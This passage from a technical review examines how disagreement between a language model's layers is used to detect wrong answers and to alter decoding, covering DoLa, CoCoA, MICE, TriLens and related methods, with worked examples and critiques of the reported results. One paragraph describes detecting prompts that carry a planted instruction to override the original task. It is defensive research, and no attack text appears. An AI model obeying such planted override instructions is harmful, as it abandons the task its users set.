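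One method without any training shows why a single number may be too few. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden vectors of all output tokens at each layer, which gives one vector per layer for the whole answer. For each step from one layer to the next, they measure the distance $M$ between the two vectors and the angle $A$ between them. On Qwen2-7B, right answers had longer steps than wrong ones but smaller angles. A measure of total change would mix two effects with opposite signs, so their simpler score subtracts one from the other:

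$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A(h_\ell,h_{\ell+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the averaged embedding before the first layer. Dividing by the distance and angle between the first and last vectors corrects for answers whose vectors start and end far apart.

On mathematics problems, this score had an average AUROC of 0.694 over seven models, compared with 0.661 for output entropy. But on Qwen1.5-7B the signal was reversed, with an AUROC of 0.384. A second version treats each step's distance and angle as the polar coordinates of a point, averages the points, and takes the distance of the average from the origin. Its AUROC on Qwen1.5-7B was 0.772. The formula that combines the measurements can therefore determine whether a higher score indicates a correct or an incorrect answer. A trained classifier can learn the combination for each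 model from examples, but it needs answers labeled as correct or incorrect, and it may learn peculiarities of the dataset instead of signs of error.

### Maps of the divergence between layers

Badash and colleagues train such a classifier on the full matrix of divergences between layers. For a classification task, they examine the token that names the predicted class. For an open question, they examine either the last generated token or the exact words of the answer, which a separate procedure locates. They apply a softmax to each layer's hidden vector there and compute the matrix of KL divergences described earlier, which they call a signature map.

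An optional step replaces each divergence $S$ with $1-e^{-\alpha S}$, so that very large divergences don't obscure small ones. With $\alpha=1$, divergences of 0.1, 1 and 10 become 0.095, 0.63 and almost exactly 1.

The team then fed the numbers in the map to LightGBM, which builds boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the divergence from layer 12 to layer 20 exceeds 0.4, and each new tree reduces the errors left by earlier ones. The output is a probability that the answer is right. The team trained a separate classifier for each model and task. Their main baseline was a linear probe on the hidden vector itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 4,096 numbers, while the map has 1,024.

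The first of their two metrics is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Suppose one sorts the answers from most to least suspicious and flags them one at a time. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong answers flagged so far. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision values measured each time a wrong answer is flagged. If five answers are ranked wrong, right, wrong, right, right, the precision is 1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is about 0.83.

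Ranking answers at random gives an AUPRC about equal to the error rate, so AUPRC, unlike AUROC, has no fixed value for guessing. The maps had an AUPRC of 0.49 for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, which would be strong if the model got 20% of the questions wrong but poor if it got 45% wrong.

The second metric is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Badash and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1, so higher is better and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.75. The score depends on calibration as well as ranking.

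The table shows how many percentage points the maps gained or lost against the probe, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | AUPRC, same dataset | AUPRC, other datasets | Brier, same dataset | Brier, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.80 | +2.86 | +4.88 | +21.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | −1.37 | +0.95 | +1.52 | +4.35 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.72 | +1.35 | +3.38 | +4.28 |

The probe ranked answers slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, and the maps did slightly better on datasets not used in training. A map discards most of the detail in the vectors, and some of that detail is probably specific to one task, which would explain both results.

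The gain of 21 Brier points overstates the maps' advantage, because most of it probably comes from the probe's probabilities being badly off on new datasets. The maps' squared error can't be below zero, so the probe's average error on those datasets must have been at least 0.21, nearly as bad as the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. The two methods differed by less than three points in ranking. The team didn't recalibrate either method, and doing so with a few answers marked right or wrong from the new dataset might have closed much of the gap.

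A test on a compressed model has the same problem. The team trained the classifiers on Qwen3-14B at full precision and applied them to a version with 4-bit weights. The maps did better on both metrics, averaging an AUPRC of 0.820 against 0.800 and a Brier score of 0.370 against 0.317 (higher is better here for both). But a constant prediction of 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.75, far above either method, so neither method's probabilities were usable without adjustment.

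The direction in which divergence is measured between two layers did not matter. In seven comparisons, the team replaced KL divergence with JSD, which is the same in both directions. KL had the higher AUPRC in five, by at most 0.0033, and JSD in two, by up to 0.029, so JSD was slightly ahead on average. Which layers differ does seem to matter, but the pattern varies by model. In Mistral-7B, the classifier relied mostly on pairs of layers close together, while in Qwen3-14B distant pairs counted almost as much. A detector trained on one model would probably have to be retrained for another.

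The experiment's largest gap is that it omits entropy and the top-two margin. Badash and colleagues argue that such scores don't use internal signals and are unreliable when the data change. They did compare the maps with LOS-Net, a network trained on output probabilities, using Mistral-7B. The maps had the higher AUPRC in four of six pairings of training and test data, but LOS-Net's figures are identical for all three training sets, which suggests that the comparison repeats a single result.

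This omission matters because the model computes its output probabilities from the last hidden vector, so a map or a probe could succeed just by recovering the model's confidence indirectly. The results show that a map can replace a probe with little loss in performance, but not that either one is better than the output probabilities.

### Detectors compared with the model's own confidence

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) include that comparison in *MICE for CATs*. Their detector assesses tool calls, the short commands a model writes to make another program, for example, look up a fact or delete a file. They suspected that a call that forms gradually over the second half of the layers deserves more trust than one that changes drastically in the last few, even if the final probabilities are the same.

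After the model writes a tool call, MICE applies the logit lens to each earlier layer and takes the top token at every position, which gives one rough draft of the call per layer. It then scores each draft's similarity to the final call with BERTScore, which uses a separate language model to compare texts. In early trials, this worked much better than comparing the layers' probability distributions. A 32-layer model yields 31 similarity scores. A classifier takes these scores and the model's raw confidence, which is the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens, excluding tokens used only for formatting.

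The team trained the classifiers on 1,500 marked calls to 50 tools and tested them on another 750. They scored each detector by its usefulness. A correct call earns 1 point, a wrong call costs $c$ points, and making no call earns nothing. If the call is right with probability $p$, making it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The penalty for a harmless mistake might be 1/9 of a point, so a confidence above 0.1 is enough. If the penalty is 9 points, the confidence has to be above 0.9. The table shows the average points per request across all thresholds for two kinds of classifier. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can use combinations of layers that logistic regression can't.

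| Inputs | Classifier | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | Logistic regression | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| Layers only | Logistic regression | 0.108 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Both | Logistic regression | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Layers only | Random forest | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Both | Random forest | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |

Adding the layers to confidence as inputs to a logistic regression gained only 0.005 to 0.016 points. The full random forest gained 0.024 to 0.040 over the confidence-only regression, so the layers contain useful information, but mostly in combination. Confidence was still the most important single input. In the forest for Llama3-8B, it was about three times as important as any layer. The weights on the layers had no clear pattern, so they don't confirm that late changes in particular signal errors.

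MICE was no better calibrated than the model's confidence after recalibration on the same 1,500 calls. Its advantage in usefulness also disappeared for tools missing from its training data, where it did about as well as recalibrated confidence fitted with examples from every tool. This may be because the drafts reveal which tool the model is calling, and the forest had learned which tools the model handles badly. If so, part of the gain came from identifying the tool rather than from disagreement between layers.

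A broader test comes from Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, who used nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,000 four-option questions from each of five datasets. The method follows the feed-forward networks only. Let $m_\ell$ be the vector that the feed-forward network in layer $\ell$ adds at the end of the prompt, and let $s_\ell$ be the sum of these additions so far. The sums trace a path through the layers, and eleven features describe its shape at each layer. Three examples are

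$$\cos(m_{\ell-1},m_\ell),\qquad \cos(s_\ell,s_L),\qquad \frac{\lVert s_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{k\le\ell}\lVert m_k\rVert}$$

The first feature measures whether consecutive additions point the same way, and the second measures how closely the path so far points towards its end. The third is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 if the additions cancel out. With additions of (3, 0) and (0, 4), the path has a length of 7 but ends only 5 from its start, so the third feature is 5/7, or about 0.71. Two of the eleven features are the same quantity under different names.

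A logistic regression takes each feature both on its own and multiplied by the model's top probability, so a bend in the path across layers can have more weight when the model is confident. Training the regression requires answers labeled correct or incorrect for each model and dataset.

Eusebi and colleagues measure the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. Suppose a system answers only the questions on which it is most confident. AURC is its error rate on those questions, averaged over every possible share of questions answered, so lower is better. If four answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. A random order gives, on average, an AURC equal to the overall error rate.

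The next table shows their results, averaged over the nine models and multiplied by 100. The last column is for a larger classifier trained on the hidden vectors from every layer.

| Dataset | Top probability | Path features only | Path features and top probability | Full hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.1 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
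| HellaSwag (common sense) | 13.0 | 12.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| HaluDial (dialogue) | 23.3 | 17.7 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| HaluSum (summaries) | 34.2 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 10.8 |

The combined detector beat top probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, and the path features alone did so in 35. These results are the best evidence so far that a model's layers contain information about errors that its top probability lacks. The gain was tiny on reading questions, where top probability already worked well. It was very large on summaries, but the full hidden vectors did much better still, which means that the path features leave out much of the extra information.

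The paper reports that the combined detector matches or beats the full vectors in 24 combinations, but its full results show this in only 10. In another 20, the detector is within two points of the full vectors.

The comparison with top probability is also uneven, because the detector learned from thousands of marked answers and top probability involves no training. The largest gains came where top probability did worst. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, top probability had an AURC of 50.5, which is worse than a random order unless the model gets more than half of the questions wrong. A model that picks "A" too often, for instance, could produce this result, and a classifier trained on only the four output probabilities might learn to correct for it. The experiment didn't include such a classifier, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using the layers and how much from training on marked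 answers.

The team also grouped answers by top probability and measured AUROC within each group. This nearly holds final-layer confidence fixed, which the studies of untrained scores did not do. Within groups, top probability usually performed near chance, as expected given its narrow range. The detector did better in nearly all groups, with the largest gains among answers of medium and high confidence.

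Qwen2.5-14B gave two of its answers to MMLU questions a probability of about 0.97 each, but one was wrong. Only the wrong answer's path already pointed towards its end in the first third of the layers, so in this case early agreement accompanied the error. On summaries, however, the same model's errors were more common when the path turned towards its end late. The useful features changed with the task, and a detector trained on four datasets beat top probability on the fifth in only some cases.

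### What relations between layers add

A detector can also use many layers without comparing them. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens to three vectors at every layer: the attention output, the feed-forward network output, and the residual stream. They keep only the entropy of each result as a measure of uncertainty, which gives 96 numbers for Llama-3-8B. They feed these numbers to a small neural network trained on about 8,000 labeled examples per dataset.

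Across three models and four question-answering datasets, TriLens had an average AUROC of 0.91. The best of six earlier methods, ICR Probe, averaged 0.79. ICR Probe uses one number per layer to describe how the layer updates the residual stream. Output entropy averaged over the answer reached 0.68.

The team then tested whether disagreement between layers improves error detection beyond these entropies. They calculated the JSD between each layer's prediction and the final one and trained the same network on it. With JSD alone, the network had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 on the four datasets, but adding JSD to the entropies raised the AUROC by less than 0.001 on average. A measure of disagreement between the attention and feed-forward readings within each layer added about as little. The entropies already contained most of the information about errors that layer disagreement provided.

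The final layer accounted for much of the signal on some datasets. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the residual stream at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.834 alone, compared with 0.886 for all 96 numbers. Average output entropy, one of the baselines, scored only 0.593 on the same model and dataset. Both are entropies of the final prediction, so the difference must come largely from which tokens each one uses and how it combines them. A poorly chosen measure of final-layer confidence can therefore make any new detector look better than it is.

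It is also doubtful that TriLens detects the model's own mistakes. Yang and colleagues ran the models over prepared texts, and for two of the datasets they used the labels that came with the data. A model may assign a low probability to a false sentence written by someone else and still generate a similar one itself. The location of the signal is another reason for doubt. With Gemma-2-9B, the most informative single layer was among the first three of 42 on two datasets, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. Layers that early probably contain little information about whether an answer is true, so the signal may reflect differences in wording or length between the true and false texts.

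TriLens still performed well when trained on one dataset and tested on another, with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for ICR Probe. Its performance is therefore less likely to come entirely from the quirks of a single dataset, although different datasets can share the same quirks.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) has a more favourable result for disagreement, but its method is the least well tested. The method computes the cosine distance between neighbouring layers for every generated token. A small network combines these distances with a summary of the vectors from all layers and the change in that summary since the previous token. The method needs marked answers for training and adds about 1.2% to the running time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B was 0.755, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy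 with five sampled answers.

In this experiment, the distances alone scored an AUROC of 0.701, the features without distances 0.672, and output entropy 0.558. When Badu shuffled the order of the layers, the full detector fell to 0.583. The test set held only about 123 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04. The gap between the distances and the other features suggests that changes between layers were more informative than the vectors themselves, but it could easily be chance, and so could the lead over semantic entropy.

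The layers can also help decide which answers to keep. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on *conformal prediction*, a procedure that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The procedure scores sampled answers to a batch of questions with known answers, then finds the cut-off that a right answer passes with, say, 90% probability. For a new question, it returns every sampled answer above the cut-off. If the new questions come from the same source as the old ones, the sets contain a right answer at least 90% of the time. Like CALM's guarantee, this holds even if the score is poor. A poor score only makes the sets larger, so their average size measures the score's quality.

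The score in this case depends on how much each layer's support for an answer $y$ increases when the model sees the question $x$:

$$I_\ell = H_\ell(y\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(y\mid x)$$

$H_\ell$ is the average negative log-probability that layer $\ell$ assigns to the tokens of the answer, with the question ($x$) or without it ($\varnothing$). If a layer assigns a one-token answer a probability of 0.02 without the question and 0.32 with it, the question contributes 4 bits at that layer. The method adds up these contributions over all layers, rescales the totals across the sampled answers, and averages the result with the share of samples that gave the same answer. It needs 10 to 50 samples per question, so it takes far more compute than the other detectors in this section.

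The team set the cut-off on one subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested it on another. Averaged over five models, the answer sets missed the right answer 11.9% of the time and contained 1.80 answers, compared with 14.4% and 2.17 for SConU-Pro, a method that uses only the model's output. The gain was smaller when the team set and tested the cut-off on questions from the same medical exam. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the miss rate fell from 23.2% to 22.6% and the average set size from 1.70 to 1.63.

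The paper didn't test the two halves of the score separately, or a version that uses only the last layer, so the improvement might come from the last layer's response to the question, or from combining that response with the count of samples. The score also adds the layers' support together instead of comparing it, so even a clear benefit from the earlier layers would not show that the benefit came from disagreement between layers.

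### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Some methods use the layers to detect that an *input* is unlike what the model normally handles. One of them, BLOOD, by Jelenić and colleagues (2024), needs neither training data nor changes to the model. As Badash and colleagues describe it, BLOOD relies on the observation that the step from one layer to the next is smoother for familiar inputs. It measures smoothness with the derivatives of the next layer's vector with respect to the current one:

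$$\phi_\ell=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{\ell+1,i}}{\partial h_{\ell,j}}\right)^2$$

A high value means a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ would greatly change the vector at the next layer. For a layer that doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, the value is $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$. With vectors of width 4,096, each layer has nearly 17 million such derivatives, so one can estimate the sum instead of computing it exactly.

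The smoothness that BLOOD measures is different from the distance between layers. If a layer added the same large vector to every input, the cosine distance between its input and output might be large, but its derivatives, and therefore its BLOOD score, would be the same as if it had added nothing.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on the related problem of detecting prompts that contain a planted instruction to override the original task. They recorded the probability of each permitted answer at every layer and gave the resulting paths to standard outlier detectors trained only on ordinary prompts. The detectors identified the malicious prompts with high accuracy. This method needs no examples of attacks or labeled answers.

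Neither result shows that the layers reveal wrong answers, because a model can be wrong about an ordinary question and right about an unusual one. The earlier question about Australia's capital is ordinary, and a model may process it just as smoothly when it answers "Sydney" as when it answers "Canberra". A question full of spelling mistakes is unusual but may be easy.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unusual, and the model gets 30% of those wrong and 10% of the others. It then makes 15 errors on the unusual questions and 95 on the rest. A perfect detector of unusual questions would catch only 15 of the 110 errors, and 35 of its 50 warnings would be for correct answers. As an error detector, it would have an AUROC of 0.55, even though errors are three times as common on the questions it flags.

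Detectors of unusual inputs may be more useful as a check on the trained error detectors, which lost accuracy on new datasets and, for MICE, on new tools. A user warned that an input is unlike the training examples would know when the error detector's probabilities are least reliable.

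## Experiments that use layer differences to change the output

Some methods use the differences between layers to change what the model writes, instead of only warning the user about errors. DoLa favours words whose probability rises late in the network, while CoCoA penalises phrases whose hidden vectors keep changing. Both papers report more truthful answers. This may be evidence that the differences carry information about errors, although the two methods use them in almost opposite ways.

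### How DoLa contrasts two layers

DoLa stands for "decoding by contrasting layers". Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, apply the logit lens to a set of candidate layers each time the model is about to produce a token. They pick the layer $M$ whose prediction has the largest JSD from the final one. They then score each token $v$ by how much its log-probability has risen since that layer:

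$$M=\arg\max_{\ell}\ \mathrm{JSD}(p_\ell,\,p_L),\qquad s(v)=\log p_L(v)-\log p_M(v)$$

A plausibility filter removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final-layer probability. A softmax then turns the remaining tokens' scores into probabilities, so each token's new probability is proportional to the ratio $p_L(v)/p_M(v)$.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. The early layer gives Seattle a probability of 0.45 and Olympia 0.10, and the final layer gives them 0.50 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would wrongly output Seattle. DoLa divides each final probability by the early one, which gives 1.11 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 22% for Seattle and 78% for Olympia. The filter is needed because ratios are erratic for unlikely words. If Spokane rose from 0.001 to 0.02, its ratio of 20 would be the highest, but the filter would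 remove it because 0.02 is below the cut-off of 0.05.

DoLa's calculation does not depend on which city is actually the capital. If the probabilities of the two names were swapped, DoLa would replace a correct "Olympia" with "Seattle". The method helps only if the probabilities of right answers tend to rise in later layers than those of the wrong answers they compete with.

### What a late change marks

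Chuang and colleagues base this assumption on how LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", predictions from the upper layers still differed greatly from the final prediction. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the difference became very small from the middle layers on. They infer that the upper layers add factual knowledge.

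They also ran the model on about 3,250 passages of news text and found, for each token, the layer whose prediction was furthest from the final layer's. This was the embedding before the first layer for 76% of ordinary tokens and 36% of tokens in names. It was layer 22 or later for 22% of ordinary tokens and 58% of tokens in names.

This pattern shows where the text needs a fact, whether or not the model gets that fact right. In LLaMA's answer about Soyinka, the predictions changed in the late layers even though the name and date were correct. A user who treated late change as a warning would have doubted a correct answer.

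DoLa needs a finer difference, between right and wrong candidates for the same position. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, looked for this difference on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the models they plotted, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both stayed low and then began to spike at the same layer. Kim and colleagues also found nearly aligned curves for right and wrong answers. If both candidates rise together, subtracting an early layer does little to separate them.

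### DoLa's gains and their possible causes

The table shows results for the four original LLaMA models as percentages, with ordinary decoding first and DoLa second. MC1 is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the right option gets the highest score. For the next three columns, a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged open-ended answers to TruthfulQA. A refusal ("I have no comment") counts as truthful but not informative.

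| Model | MC1 | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Refusals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 50.2 → 54.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

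The smallest model gained the most on MC1, but its accuracy on school mathematics stayed flat. The 33B model's MC1 score fell, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the metric's sensitivity to small fluctuations. Its truthfulness also fell, because it refused to answer far less often. If every refusal counted as truthful, the share of its answers that were truthful rose from about 39% to 53%, so DoLa did more than replace refusals with guesses.

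It is less clear whether the contrast between layers caused this improvement. Chuang and colleagues also penalized repeated tokens, because DoLa tended to produce repetitive text. In common software, this penalty also applies to words in the prompt, and the TruthfulQA prompt includes the refusal phrase, so the penalty alone could make refusals rarer. Adding the penalty to ordinary decoding worsened performance on StrategyQA and GSM8K, but that test doesn't cover refusals.

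Chuang and colleagues tested several variants on LLaMA-7B with multiple-choice questions. MC2 is the share of the total score given to the correct options.

| Version | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 63.8 |
| DoLa with the final softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 |
| Contrast with the embedding only | 31.6 | 61.7 |
| Contrast with layer 30 throughout | 34.5 | 68.3 |

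DoLa gained 6.6 points on MC1, and contrasting the final layer with just the embedding gained 6.0. The embedding depends only on the latest token, so its prediction contains no information about the question. Most of the gain therefore didn't require a layer that had started computing an answer.

On this task, a fixed layer did better than one chosen by JSD. But the choice of layer does matter on FACTOR, where the model must pick the accurate continuation of a passage. Contrasting with a random layer there lowered accuracy in three of the four models. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results equal to or better than DoLa's on TruthfulQA and FACTOR from choosing the layer by attention instead of JSD.

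The softmax row shows a scoring problem. Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax for these questions because benchmark scores were higher without it. Da Silva and colleagues point out that the raw scores are not log-probabilities, so adding them up can favor longer answers. If the early layer spread its probability evenly over LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, the subtraction would add 10.4 to the score of every token that passes the filter. An answer with one extra token would get an extra 10.4 points whether or not it was true. Restoring the softmax halves the gain on MC2 but barely changes MC1.

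The range of candidate layers also needs tuning. In validation, the upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA and the lower ones for FACTOR and GSM8K. Chuang and colleagues suggest this is because short answers consist mostly of key facts, while long ones contain many words that need no correction. The explanation is plausible, but a user with a new task would still need marked answers to choose the range.

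### Where DoLa fails

Da Silva and colleagues retested DoLa on ten models, with the softmax restored. For each model, they tried different layer ranges and filter thresholds and reported the setting with the highest MC1, which should favour DoLa. MC1 rose from 0.26 to 0.32 for the first LLaMA and from 0.23 to 0.26 for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same in five models and fell in three. The largest fall was from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B.

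One reason may be that the early predictions are nearly uniform. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured DoLa's early layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 trivia questions. The layer's average entropy was 11.75 nats, and the maximum for that model's vocabulary is 11.76. On average, fewer than one of its top 25 tokens was among the final layer's top 25. Subtracting a nearly uniform distribution changes every token's score by almost the same amount, so the ranking hardly changes. At that entropy, the log-probabilities typically vary by only about 0.15 between tokens, which is enough to reverse only a near-tie.

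Yet on TruthfulQA, DoLa lowered the same model's share of truthful answers from 88.9% to 79.1% and raised its share of informative ones from 42.0% to 66.5%. Either DoLa used a layer with less uniform predictions on this task, or something other than the contrast caused these changes. The repetition penalty, which Yu and colleagues also used, is an obvious candidate.

The combined score rose from 37.3 to 52.6 even though truthfulness fell. Yu and colleagues calculate this score by multiplying the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, which can mislead. For example, a model that refused half the questions and gave false but informative answers to the rest would score 50% on each measure and 25 combined, although none of its answers would be both truthful and informative.

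Yu and colleagues' own method, PruneCD, contrasts the full model with a copy that skips a few layers but still runs to the end. The copy predicts less well than the full model, but the two share about 15 of their top 25 tokens. With PruneCD, truthfulness rose to 92.8% and the combined score to 79.0. The team chose which layers to skip by testing which ones reduced TruthfulQA accuracy most when removed, so this method also depends on labeled answers. Its success suggests that the weaker model in a contrast still needs to be competent, which an early layer that wasn't trained to predict tokens directly often isn't.

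DoLa's contrast between layers can make small models less accurate. With GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it lowered accuracy on the news part of FACTOR from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model stores too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ in a useful way.

The problem with non-English text has the same cause. Zhu and colleagues traced it to early predictions being in a different language from the final ones. The subtraction then penalises words for being in the wrong language, regardless of whether they are true. Zhu and colleagues skipped a set of bottom layers to get a more useful prediction to subtract, which improved written reasoning in 11 languages.

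Sun and colleagues measured how often FLAN-T5 models followed checkable instructions. DoLa raised the rate from 20.4% to 22.9% in the smallest model, left it almost unchanged in the large model (26.9% to 26.7%), and lowered it in the other two (26.4% to 23.0%, and 28.8% to 25.3%).

One of their examples shows how the method can fail. The prompt asked for a blog post ending with "Naomi thanks you for reading." The XL model wrote only that sentence, which was enough to pass the check. With DoLa, it wrote something closer to a blog post but left the sentence out. Sun and colleagues explain that the intermediate layers already predicted the required ending, so the contrast gave it a low score and promoted the ordinary prose that emerged in later layers. DoLa helped in the earlier example of "lacking" because the required word emerged late, and the contrast moved it from fifth place to first.

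### Penalising disagreement between middle layers

CoCoA, which Subbalakshmi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, treats change between a model's middle layers as a sign of error. They argue that the model recalls facts in these layers, so the hidden vectors there should change more from layer to layer when recall fails.

The method acts only where the model has a real choice. If at least one other token has 30% or more of the top token's probability, the model continues from each such token to produce several candidate phrases. Elsewhere, it simply outputs the top token. Each phrase $S$ gets a disagreement score $D(S)$, which is one of the two averages of cosine distance described earlier (between consecutive middle layers, or between the middle layers and the final one). CoCoA then picks the phrase with the highest value of one of these formulas:

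$$\log p_S-\alpha D(S)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \log p_S\,\big(1+\alpha D(S)\big)$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability of the phrase and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the right-hand formula, the penalty grows as the phrase becomes less likely. Suppose one phrase has a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.40, and another has −2.2 and 0.15. The first ranks higher on probability alone. With $\alpha=1$, the left-hand formula gives scores of −2.40 and −2.35, and the right-hand one gives −2.80 and −2.53, so the second phrase ranks higher under both.

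Subbalakshmi and colleagues mostly used the right-hand formula. The table shows truthfulness multiplied by informativeness on open-ended TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Greedy decoding | DoLa | CoCoA, consecutive layers | CoCoA, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8 | 44.1 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.9 | 48.7 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 32.1 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7 | 27.5 | 40.2 | 39.2 |
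| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.2 | 34.3 | 51.9 | 51.6 |

On the Llama model, CoCoA scored 12.39 points higher than greedy decoding, which always outputs the most probable token. It scored only 1.57 points higher than the next-best method, DeCoRe, which contrasts the model with a copy that has certain attention heads switched off. On the two largest Qwen models, CoCoA scored slightly below greedy decoding.

DoLa beat greedy decoding only on the Llama model. On Qwen2.5-14B, it raised refusals from 22.5% to 54.5%, whereas it had lowered them on the original LLaMA models. It also lowered exact matches on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 48.3% to 39.0%, and cut CodeLlama's success on short programming tasks from 32% to 14%. Subbalakshmi and colleagues used the upper half of the layers throughout, a setting Chuang and colleagues had recommended only for short factual answers, so some of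 these losses may come from a poor setting.

Unlike greedy decoding, CoCoA compares whole phrases and penalises disagreement between layers. A test with $\alpha=0$ isolates the effect of comparing phrases, because the method then chooses between them by probability alone. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent, and the last row uses $\alpha=1$ and consecutive layers.

| Version | Refusals | Truthful | Informative | Truthful, refusals excluded | Informative, refusals excluded |
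|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 13.5 | 66.0 | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Phrases, no penalty | 23.3 | 76.3 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Phrases with penalty | 22.1 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 73.7 | 82.6 |

Comparing phrases accounted for 4.4 of the 12.4 points in the combined score, and the disagreement penalty accounted for the other 8. But the penalty worked mainly by making answers more informative. Among questions the model answered, comparing phrases raised truthfulness by 11.2 points, and the penalty added 1.8. With roughly 630 answered questions, each truthfulness percentage has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the penalty's effect on truthfulness could be due to chance. If disagreement marks false statements, the penalty should have improved truthfulness most.

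The result also depends on which layers count as the middle. In a separate comparison, layers 10 to 21 gave a combined score of 48.1, narrower ranges gave 45.1 to 45.9, and all layers gave 42.8, only slightly above the 42.2 without a penalty. Subbalakshmi and colleagues chose the middle third based on earlier research, but they confirmed the choice on the same benchmark.

They also report that their scores differ between supported and hallucinated answers, with p-values below $10^{-24}$ on TruthfulQA. These scores include the probability of the answer, so the test doesn't show that disagreement separates the two groups.

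The averaging could also favour longer phrases for reasons unrelated to truth. Differences between individual tokens partly cancel out in a longer phrase, so its average vector may look steadier. Longer phrases are often more informative, which would fit the pattern in the table, though the experiment doesn't measure this.

### Choosing stable layers in image models

Li and colleagues use stability to decide which layers to trust when a model describes a picture. In their method, SAKED, each layer's stability is the sum of three scores. The first measures whether attention heads focus on the same part of the picture, the second whether the layer's prediction is close to its neighbour's, and the third whether attention stays in place from one token to the next. SAKED subtracts the logits of the least stable layer from those of the most stable one, then adds a fraction of the resulting prediction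 to the ordinary output, but only for the 20 most likely tokens.

Across five models, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 42.8% with greedy decoding to 35.0%, but rose to 53.0% with DoLa. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to DoLa's neglect of visual information.

One test removed each component of the method in turn in four of the models. On average, 35.7% of captions had a missing object with the full method, compared with 42.3% with greedy decoding and 38.6% without the score that compares neighbouring layers. So disagreement between layers may account for nearly half of the improvement. But removing any other component raised the average about as much (to between 38.1% and 38.6%), and over half of the increase from removing the layer score came from InstructBLIP alone. Each model described only 500 pictures. With the full method, LLaVA-1.5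 scored 39.6% in the main results and 38.0% in this test, which gives an idea of how much the figures vary.

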